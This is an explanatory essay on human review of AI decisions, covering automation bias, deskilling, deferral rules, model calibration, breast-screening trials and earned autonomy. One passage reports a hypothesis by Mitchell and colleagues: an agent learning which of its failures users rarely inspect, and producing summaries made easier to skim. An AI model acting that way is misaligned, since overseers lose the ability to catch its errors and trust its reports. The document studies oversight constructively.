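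*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. They gave one estimate without AI advice and one with it. In 560 assisted assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 abandoned a correct answer. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

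The most reassuring result comes from a randomised trial in lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. They were right with the AI after being wrong without it in 477 cases, and gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in only 12. Patients would clearly gain from this, but the pathologists were much less reliable at catching the AI's errors than at using its help. Harm was rare mainly because the AI was wrong only 120 times. In 81 of those cases, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. That leaves at most 39 cases in which a pathologist who was right alone could have resisted a wrong AI, and in 12 of them, nearly a third, the pathologist accepted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

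Who takes part in an experiment also affects its result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The evidence was much weaker where experts did something close to their real job. But an office can recreate the online workers' incentives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. The Nevada plan to investigate referees only when they disagree with the machine would similarly make disagreement more burdensome.

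Part of the effect may have little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the medical advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI output. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. A junior colleague's wrong recommendation might therefore mislead a senior reviewer just as easily as a machine's.

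People can also stop thinking for themselves when they consult a chatbot. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school coined the term "cognitive surrender" in a working paper released in January 2026. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes their definition: a person "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own". Their participants solved short reasoning puzzles in which the intuitive answer is wrong, and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. Participants with the chatbot were about 25 percentage points more accurate than those without it when it was right, and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying participants and giving them feedback improved their performance but did not remove the pattern. Puzzles with one correct answer are very different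 from a contested benefits claim, where a reviewer would have even less chance of discovering that the chatbot had misled her.

### Whether skill fades

The most discussed evidence that AI erodes professional skill is a single study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The tool was then on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall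 of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

Even with the tool on, the rate was 25.3%, lower than before anyone had used it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

There are several reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the mix of patients changed. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but other differences could remain. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of the looking. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that neither the number of adenomas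 per patient nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

The fall was also larger among the five women than among the fourteen men. The women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall figure after AI was introduced would have been about 26%. Because the result depends so heavily on five people, the study needs to be repeated elsewhere.

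Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) found no decline in doctors' performance without AI. Their study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years and compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 matched ones without it. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved even when the tool was off, and weaker ones stayed about the same. This study has problems too. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), a favourable editorial, notes that the team included developers of the system. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers acknowledge that doctors found more invasive cancers in the group without AI (1.8% against 0.7%). They think unmeasured differences between the patients are the more likely explanation, which would mean the matching did not make the two groups fully alike.

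A drop in unaided detection would not always be a loss. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which doctors get less practice at what the tool does well and focus more on other parts of the examination. They think this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. But reviewers are there to catch the tool's mistakes, so they need to keep those skills.

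Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Casner and others, in which pilots who relied on automation largely kept their manual flying skills but got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. The skills that declined are closer to what a reviewer of ambiguous cases needs.

### Who takes the blame

A rule that requires human review may do harm if reviewers can't catch the machine's mistakes. Ben Green argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. The promise of review still makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, because officials can answer any complaint about accuracy by pointing to the reviewer. The reviewer is also the obvious person to blame if someone is harmed. In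 a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green calls this a "loophole" that lets agencies "shirk accountability".

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher, studied earlier accidents with automated systems. In a 2019 paper quoted by The Straits Times, she wrote that the human in a complex automated system may become a "moral crumple zone", which "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system malfunctions. The name refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human protects the technology and the company behind it.

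A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 fits Bainbridge's description fairly well. A self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road while the safety driver was looking at her phone. American crash investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was plainly at fault, but Uber had also given her the kind of watching job that Bainbridge warned people do badly.

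Green wanted to replace this reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for that decision, and produce evidence that any human review it proposes will work. The public could then examine the agency's justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it. To provide that evidence, a benefits agency would have to plant errors in a trial and report how many its caseworkers caught, instead of just promising that they will catch them.

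This burden of proof is sensible, but a trial shows how reviewers behave in their first weeks, when they are alert and know they are being tested. If Bainbridge is right, the agency would have to repeat the trial after a year. A person would also still need to reopen cases like that of the claimant in intensive care, and Green's proposal allows this where there is evidence that it works.

### Oversight that wears out the overseer

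Mitchell and colleagues agree with much of the critics' diagnosis, but think that better design can repair human review. Their August 2026 position paper summarises the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer" and applies this idea to AI agents. Someone who uses an agent must finish her own work while supervising the agent's plan, tools and intermediate results, which appear faster than she can read them. Developers who oversee coding agents resort to shortcuts, such as treating the agent's stated plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

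Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that careless approvals, once they become training data, could make later systems harder to review. If a developer counts a tired user's approval of a fluent, confident summary as a success, the system may learn to produce summaries that are even easier to skim. An agent might also learn which of its failures users rarely inspect. They present this loop as a possibility and do not report having observed it in full.

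The pessimists' evidence for lasting mental decline is weaker than their evidence for inattention. They rely partly on users' own accounts and partly on a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Margondai and colleagues point out that this study had 54 participants and no peer review, and that a published comment has since criticised its analysis. Experience with older tools doesn't support the pessimists either, since reviews of classroom studies found that calculators improved pupils' problem-solving skills.

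Mitchell and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection, that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That is a good reason to expect closer supervision to be harder, but it does not show that her abilities decline permanently. The distinction matters because a break can help a tired reviewer but won't restore lost skill, which requires retraining.

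### Which repairs have worked

Mitchell and colleagues list more than a dozen fixes but test none of them. Other researchers have tried versions of some of them, mostly in short experiments.

A reviewer can record her own answer before she sees the AI's, so that the AI's answer does not anchor her judgement. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this design and two others, which made people wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. About 200 online participants made choices about food. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but they did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* had also given their own estimates first, and they still abandoned 38 correct ones.

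A Nevada referee who had to reach his own decision before seeing the draft would need about the original three hours, and the state would lose the time saving that justified the system. An agency could instead use the method on a random sample of files, to at least learn how often its reviewers change their minds after seeing the machine's answer, and in which direction.

A related remedy is to show the reviewer the best arguments for each possible answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people to answer hard questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong but not more accurate overall. In a second study, participants could research the model's answers online, and they became more confident in those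 answers, even the wrong ones. Extra checking therefore does not always improve review, at least when reviewers lack specialist knowledge.

An organisation can plant known errors in a reviewer's queue and see whether she catches them. Airport security similarly adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In a 2007 follow-up to the experiment on rare items, Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts of images in which targets were common, and told them when they missed one. The volunteers then missed fewer rare targets, largely because they had become more willing to report one, which also means more false alarms.

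Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer. The method suits some kinds of ambiguity much better than others. An agency can plant a file in which the declared income contradicts a payslip, because everyone will agree that the reviewer should have noticed, but it can't plant a wrong answer about whether a claimant's hardship is "exceptional" if competent reviewers disagree. Planted errors therefore test a reviewer's attention much more than her judgement. Reviewers may also resent them as surveillance, a risk that Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge for all monitoring of this kind.

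Some direct experimental evidence supports rotating people between watching a task and doing it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had participants in a flight simulation watch an automated engine display while they did other jobs. Everyone was poor at noticing the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some participants then controlled the engine task manually for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they noticed significantly more failures than those who had only watched. The benefit came from briefly returning to the same task, so sending a tired caseworker to check a different machine might not have the same effect.

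**Practice without AI.** Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the tool switched off, and separate measurement of performance with and without AI. The two colonoscopy studies accidentally tested the first suggestion, since doctors in both continued to do many examinations unaided. In Poland, 648 of the 1,382 examinations after the tool arrived were done without it, yet the detection rate fell. At the other centre, the rate held steady over three years. If the Polish decline was real, unaided work alone is not enough to prevent one.

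Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then for the same reason. But if the ability to diagnose problems fades sooner than manual control, as Casner's study suggests, hand-flying may preserve the wrong skill. The equivalent for a caseworker would be to investigate a whole claim from the beginning, including the phone call that reveals the brother's loan, rather than type up a decision the system has already prepared. That takes hours, so a department that adopted the system to save time has to be willing to spend some of that time on practice.

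## Sending only the doubtful cases to people

A caseworker who checks 200 mostly correct recommendations a day has little reason to stay alert. Her agency could instead let the system decide the clear cases and pass her only the doubtful ones. She would have more time for each file, and a larger share of the recommendations she checked would be wrong. Researchers call passing a case to a person "deferral". It makes decisions more accurate only if the system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong and people do better on those cases than the system would.

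### The rule for deferring

In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a system should decline to answer. Suppose a mistake carries a penalty of 1, a correct answer carries none, and a review by a person carries a penalty of c. If the system's best answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty is 1 − p for answering and c for deferring. The system should answer when p is greater than 1 − c and defer otherwise.

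With c at 0.2, five reviews count as much as one mistake. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) applies this figure to a yes-or-no decision. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and defers in between. It doesn't need an exact probability, because 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to yes. If c is above 0.5, the system never defers, because the more likely answer has at most a 0.5 chance of being wrong.

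*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of the rule in which the cost of review can differ between cases. A file that needs three phone calls costs more to review than one that needs a glance. Mistakes differ in cost too. Suppose that missing a cancer on a breast scan costs 20, recalling a healthy woman costs 1, and a radiologist's review costs 0.5. Calling a scan normal then has a lower expected cost than review only if the chance of cancer is below 2.5%, and recalling the woman without review has a lower expected cost only if the chance is above 50%. The radiologist reviews every scan in between, including many that are probably normal.

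Chow's rule sets the price of a review without asking how good the reviewer is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a system that is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule it would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients are better off with the system's uncertain answer. The same applies if the doctor makes more mistakes with one group of patients than with another. Madras and colleagues therefore proposed "learning to defer", which compares the two deciders on each case:

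Defer if the person's expected error + the cost of review < the system's expected error.

The older approach is provably a special case, in which the reviewer's expected error is the same for every case. Chow's c is then that constant error plus the cost of the reviewer's time.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a system from a sample of the expert's past decisions, and why it can help to train the system and its deferral rule together. Suppose there are two groups of cases, the expert is perfect on one, and the system is too simple to learn both well. If engineers train the system first and add deferral later, training fits it to both groups, and it may do badly on each. If they train the two parts together, the system can specialize in the group that the expert finds hard. However, an agency could not safely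 remove the expert later, because the system never learned her share of the work.

Both papers relied heavily on simulated experts, whose error rates stay fixed. Real reviewers get tired, and they may behave differently when every case they see is hard. Their time is also limited, so an agency's reviewers may only be able to handle 100 cases a day, even if the formula would send them more. Newer papers cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extend the method to handle several experts and control each one's workload.

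### A thousand cases

Suppose an agency has 1,000 cases with an agreed answer key, of which 900 are clear and 100 are ambiguous. The system is right in 95% of the clear cases and 60% of the ambiguous ones. People are right in 90% of the clear cases and 70% of the ambiguous ones. They do worse than the system on the clear cases because they make slips in routine work.

| Who decides | Clear cases right (of 900) | Ambiguous cases right (of 100) | Total right | Total right if the system reaches 75% on ambiguous cases |
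|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 855 | 60 | 915 | 930 |
| People alone | 810 | 70 | 880 | 880 |
| Perfect deferral | 855 | 70 | 925 | 925 |
| Flawed deferral | 853.5 | 67 | 920.5 | 925 |

With perfect deferral, people decide exactly the 100 ambiguous cases. With flawed deferral, the system sends them only 70 of those cases, along with 30 clear ones by mistake. People get 27 of the 30 clear cases right, where the system would have got 28.5. The system also decides the other 30 ambiguous cases itself, which people would have decided better.

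Perfect deferral adds 10 correct decisions for 100 reviews, so it is worth the money only if a mistake costs more than ten reviews. Flawed deferral adds 5.5 correct decisions, or about one for every 18 reviews. If the system chose 100 cases at random, only about 10 would be ambiguous, and the number of correct decisions would fall to 911.5, below what the system achieves alone. With these error rates, deferral helps only if more than a third of the deferred cases are ambiguous.

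Perfect deferral still leaves 75 mistakes, and 45 of them are in clear cases that no person reviews. People would have made 90 mistakes in those cases, so leaving them to the system is better overall. But a reviewer who sees only the doubtful files can't help the people whose claims are among the 45. Those people need a way to appeal, and the agency needs to audit a sample of the clear cases.

Now suppose a new version of the system reaches 75% accuracy on the ambiguous cases, which brings the number it gets right by itself to 930. Sending any of the ambiguous cases to a reviewer would make the decisions less accurate, because the reviewer's expected error is 30% and the system's is 25%. Learning to defer would therefore stop sending them. Chow's rule with c at 0.2 would keep sending them, because 25% is still above 20%. An agency that never updated its threshold would keep paying for reviews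 that made its decisions less accurate.

To notice this, the agency has to compare people and the system on the same cases. If it stops deferring altogether, it also stops collecting the human answers it would need to decide whether to start again. It could avoid this by still sending a small random sample of cases to reviewers who can't see the system's answers.

The calculation counts only mistakes and the cost of review. People who value answerability may accept five more mistakes per 100 ambiguous cases to have the decision made by a human who can give reasons and reconsider. That choice is defensible, but an agency that makes it should be open about the extra mistakes.

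### Whether confidence reflects mistakes

Deferral works only if the system's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. If the system in the example reports 90% confidence on ambiguous cases that it gets right only 60% of the time, a threshold of 80% sends none of them to a person. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) recounts that Giorgio Fumera and colleagues found early on that Chow's rule performs badly when the estimated probabilities are far from accurate.

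An agency can correct some overconfidence. If its records show that answers the system reports with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, the agency can treat 90% as 60%. This works as long as the system reports lower confidence for ambiguous cases than for clear ones. If it reports 90% for every case, no threshold can separate the two.

Language models have a mixed record of matching confidence to accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before the company trained it to be a helpful assistant, and much less closely afterwards. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the confidence that models stated in words clustered between 80% and 100%, whether or not their answers were right. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies.

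In 2025, models were still poorly calibrated on hard questions. Margondai and colleagues report calibration errors above 70% for the first leading models to take Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. A model that is 85% confident but right 10% of the time has an error of 75 points. The exam somewhat exaggerates the problem, because its organisers kept questions that earlier models had failed. But a deferral system has to work on the questions a model is likely to fail.

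*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025), offers an explanation for why models guess instead of admitting doubt. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that admits doubt. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of them and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by correct answers would put the older model first, although the newer one made about a third as many mistakes. Companies can therefore train models to decline much more often and still get nearly as many answers right.

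Better reasoning alone does not seem to make models decline questions they cannot properly answer. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets. Many of the questions were impossible to answer properly because they lacked information, rested on a false premise or had no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at declining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Careful instructions helped but did not solve the problem.

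An agency can ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree in meaning, rather than rely on what the model reports about itself. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested this method in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (2024). If the answers differ in meaning, the model is probably guessing. But the method misses false information the model has learned, because the model will repeat it every time.

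None of these tests covers models released in 2026, which may decline to answer more reliably. The tests are also easier to score than the cases at issue here, because a question with a false premise has a correct response (pointing out the premise) and a claim that caseworkers would disagree on does not. A system could do well on *AbstentionBench* and still confidently decide such claims.

### Asking before deferring

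A system in doubt can also ask a question. Suppose it has a 60% chance of being right about an unexplained payment into a claimant's account, and a reviewer has a 70% chance. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.1, the expected loss is 0.4 whether the system answers or defers to the reviewer (0.3 + 0.1). If one message to the claimant adds a loss of 0.05 but raises the system's chance of being right to 85%, asking reduces the expected loss to 0.2 (0.15 + 0.05).

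Models can have difficulty knowing what to ask. In *QuestBench* (2025), Li, Kim and Wang gave models problems that each lacked exactly one necessary fact and had them choose the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40 to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They often failed even on problems they could solve once they had the missing fact, so being able to solve a problem does not guarantee that a model can identify what information is missing.

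Models may also fail to ask. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and gave them to 15 models one at a time, as people often do in a chat. Performance fell by 39% on average. The models tended to assume the missing details early, propose a full solution and then stick to it. A chatbot that reads "it ends tonight" as a remark about a job may interpret later messages the same way.

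When a case is doubtful because a rule is vague, the system should pass it to someone who can interpret the rule, since a message to the claimant can't settle what the rule means.

### Cases unlike the training data

A system is sometimes wrong without showing any doubt. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for a system to decline a case. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calls these "ambiguity rejection", when similar cases have had different correct answers, and "novelty rejection", when the training data contained few or no similar cases.

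Chow's rule handles ambiguous cases much better than unfamiliar ones. Suppose a system sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and someone gives it a photograph of a fox. It has no "neither" option, so it must divide 100% between the two categories, and it may put 97% on "cat" because the fox has pointed ears and a narrow face. The photograph then passes an 80% threshold, and no person reviews it. Engineers need a separate test to catch the fox, one that measures how much a new photograph differs from the training examples.

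That test can't catch everything either. Meehl's professor with the broken leg would pass it, because all the facts that the equation uses about him are ordinary. Mozannar and Sontag hope that a system can learn where experts tend to have information that the system lacks, but this works only for patterns that recur. Letting the claimant trigger the review herself is more dependable. For instance, she could tick a box to report something that the form did not ask about.

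A whole population can also differ from the training data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's system for reading breast scans on 115,973 past examinations from Britain's National Health Service. The researchers then ran the system live on 9,266 cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. The live data differed enough from the earlier data that they had to reset the threshold. A hospital using the old threshold to decide which scans people should read would have sent the wrong number of scans to its radiologists from the first day.

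### When people find the same cases hard

In the thousand-case example, people are ten points better than the system on ambiguous cases. This advantage may not exist in practice, because a blurred scan or a vague message is hard for people too. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 cancers that doctors diagnosed after a negative screen, in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers. The AI tool gave 8 of the 18 scans a low risk score, and it marked the right place in only 3. Because screening had missed all 18 cancers, the study can't show how often people and AI fail on the same cases, but the tool would have caught few of these cancers.

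Results from brain scans are more hopeful. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three AI products read 3,902 emergency scans, of which 176 showed a bleed. At least one product flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. The second radiologist found 16 of these but missed the other 8. The products also raised false alarms, though readers could often dismiss them easily.

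People may need AI's help with the cases they find doubtful. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* tested letting an AI system make the final decision when radiologists were uncertain, and also tested combining the AI's decision with the radiologist's. On a standard measure of how well readers distinguish cancers from normal scans, combining the decisions raised the score from 83% to 88%, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers used past scans, so no patient's care depended on the result.

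Even when people have an advantage over the AI, the answer may depend on which reviewer is on duty. If a large pool of caseworkers would split 70 to 30 on an ambiguous claim, and the majority view counts as correct, a caseworker picked at random has a 70% chance of being right, as in the example.

A majority vote of three caseworkers, each judging alone, matches the pool's view 78% of the time, and a vote of five matches it 84% of the time. If the pool splits 60 to 40, a panel of three matches it only 65% of the time. In the thousand-case example, a panel of three would raise the number of correct decisions under perfect deferral to about 933, just ahead of the improved system's 930, but those three or four extra correct decisions would take 300 reviews. The gain shrinks further if the caseworkers tend to make the same mistakes, because a vote only cancels independent ones.

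Careful people often disagree widely, even with written criteria. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) describe how two researchers screened 455 papers for their literature review. Their agreement score was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They attributed the disagreement to ambiguity in applying their criteria to borderline papers, and resolved the conflicts by discussion.

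According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, two radiologists read every scan in most organised breast screening in Europe, and discussion or arbitration follows if they disagree or both suspect cancer. Disagreement is a useful sign of doubt because it doesn't depend on anyone's stated confidence. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study, two or three senior readers reviewed scans when the AI recommended recalling a woman whom the usual readers had cleared.

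An agency might afford more reviewers if each one considered only part of a case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of partial review on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The study divided each assessment into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and had inexpensive language models score all ten. When human judgements were added on just three aspects, the combined assessment predicted a paper's average review score almost as well as when they were added on all ten.

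Their method for choosing the three aspects is useful beyond peer review. It selects the aspects where a person adds most, which are those where human scores vary from paper to paper, the model's scores fail to follow that variation, and the variation affects the final result. It does not select for the largest gap between the model's scores and people's, because a model that always scores two points too high is easy to correct, and asking a person adds little. In a benefits case, the system might calculate income and check dates while the caseworker judges only whether the hardship is "exceptional".

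Tan and colleagues had a language model extract the human scores from finished reviews instead of asking reviewers about the three aspects. They warn that this probably makes the results look better than they would be in practice. A caseworker who sees only one part of a file may also miss a detail elsewhere that changes what that part means.

### Deferral in breast screening

Breast screening is a good place to test deferral because later examinations usually show who had cancer, so researchers don't have to rely on a panel's opinion. An early study with past scans reproduced the pattern of the thousand-case example. The system, from the company Vara, cleared scans it rated normal with high confidence, and Health Imaging reports that it referred the rest to a radiologist. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports that the AI alone detected 84.6% of cancers, the average radiologist 87.2%,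 and the two together 89.8%. The combination also correctly cleared more healthy women than either did alone. One of the study's lead researchers worked for Vara.

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested deferral in a working screening programme. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how Elías-Cabot and colleagues assessed the scans of 31,301 women in two ways. In the standard method, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, the commercial system Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without any person reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

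The AI method left 19,917 scans unread by people and cut the number of readings by 63.6%. It found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for the standard method, but it also recalled roughly 220 more women for further tests (5.5% instead of 4.8%). That increase was too large for the recall rate to count as no worse under the trial's standard.

The extra cancers must have come from the AI's help with the 11,384 scans that radiologists read, not from deferral, because a scan that nobody reads can't lead to a recall. The AI method found 54 cancers that the standard method missed, and missed 24 that the standard method found. Of those 24, 11 were in unread scans and 13 were in scans that radiologists read with AI. Help with reading therefore added a net 41 cancers (54 minus 13), and leaving low-scoring scans unread lost 11.

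The radiologists avoided 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each of the 11 missed cancers. This is the central comparison in Chow's rule. A health service with too few radiologists might accept this trade-off, especially if it used the time to examine the higher-risk scans more carefully. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that the missed cancers were mostly subtle and that, in 10 of the 11 cases, only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer. ScreenPoint, which makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. The full comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI method. Neither figure includes cancers that both methods missed.

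A higher cut-off spares radiologists more reading but misses more cancers. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* calculated the effect on 99,489 Norwegian examinations, in which screening had found 688 cancers. If radiologists had not read examinations that the AI scored 1 to 5, they would have had 55.4% fewer to read and missed 15 of those cancers. Extending the cut-off to 7 would have spared them another 15,297 examinations and missed 6 more cancers. The first step saves about 3,700 examinations per missed cancer, while the second saves about 2,500.

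Sweden's MASAI trial used a more cautious design, in which a person still read every scan. One radiologist read scans the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that, compared with having two radiologists read every scan, this design reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers.

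The MASAI researchers also followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, among nearly 106,000 women. The difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set. This is stronger evidence of safety than the Córdoba trial offers, though it supports reducing the number of readers from two to one, not to zero.

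Deferring cases to people doesn't save time if the delay lies elsewhere in the process. In LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five NHS trusts in England, AI flagged abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists could read them first. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* reports that patients with lung cancer did not get a diagnosis significantly sooner. The hospitals had changed the order in which people read the scans but not the rest of the route to a diagnosis.

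For now, a hospital could not simply copy the Córdoba method. ScreenPoint notes that American and European regulators have cleared Transpara only to assist a doctor who reads the scan.

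## Reducing human input as systems earn trust

Regulators could let Transpara do more than assist a doctor if further trials go well. People who see case-by-case review as temporary expect AI systems in general to be given more independence in the same way.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that people cannot approve every action in an AI agent's long chain of actions, and that developers should relax approval requirements when the agent's record justifies it, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes the usual stages of this transition. A benefits agency that followed them would begin in shadow mode, with the system proposing decisions and caseworkers making them. Later the system would act by itself, but a caseworker would still have to approve serious steps such as stopping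 someone's payments. Eventually the system would decide everything within limits the agency had set, and caseworkers would only audit samples.

Ambiguous cases would probably be the last to lose human review. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) compares reducing human input to the gradual development of self-driving cars, and keeps people involved in high-risk or ambiguous situations while the system improves.

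*Soei* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting changes to releasing software unattended. An agent reaches a level for one type of task by meeting set targets, and automatically drops back if its results get worse, for instance after a model upgrade.

*AI and Human Oversight* instead bases the amount of review on the risk of the decision. Under that approach, a system that advises on bail would keep its human reviewer even after years without a known mistake. The two approaches are compatible, since an agency can require a longer record where mistakes do more harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly recommends requiring more reliability from agents with more autonomy. It points out that coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because a person checked the output before it took effect.

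### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model that shows why review might become less valuable as a system improves. In the model, a machine tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her either allow it or switch the machine off.

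Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the person reviewing it, and stopping it is worth 0. If the chance of +10 is 60%, acting without asking her yields 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If she never errs, she allows the action only when it is good, so asking her yields 6 on average (0.6 × 10). If she blocks 10% of good actions and allows 10% of bad ones, asking yields 5 (0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10).

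| Odds that the action is good | Act | Stop | Ask a person who never errs | Ask a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

Asking a faultless person is never worse than acting, however confident the machine is, but at 95% confidence it adds only half a point. Asking the fallible person is better than acting at 60% and worse at 95%. The switch happens at 90%, where the machine is as likely to be wrong as she is. The 1,000-case example had a similar threshold.

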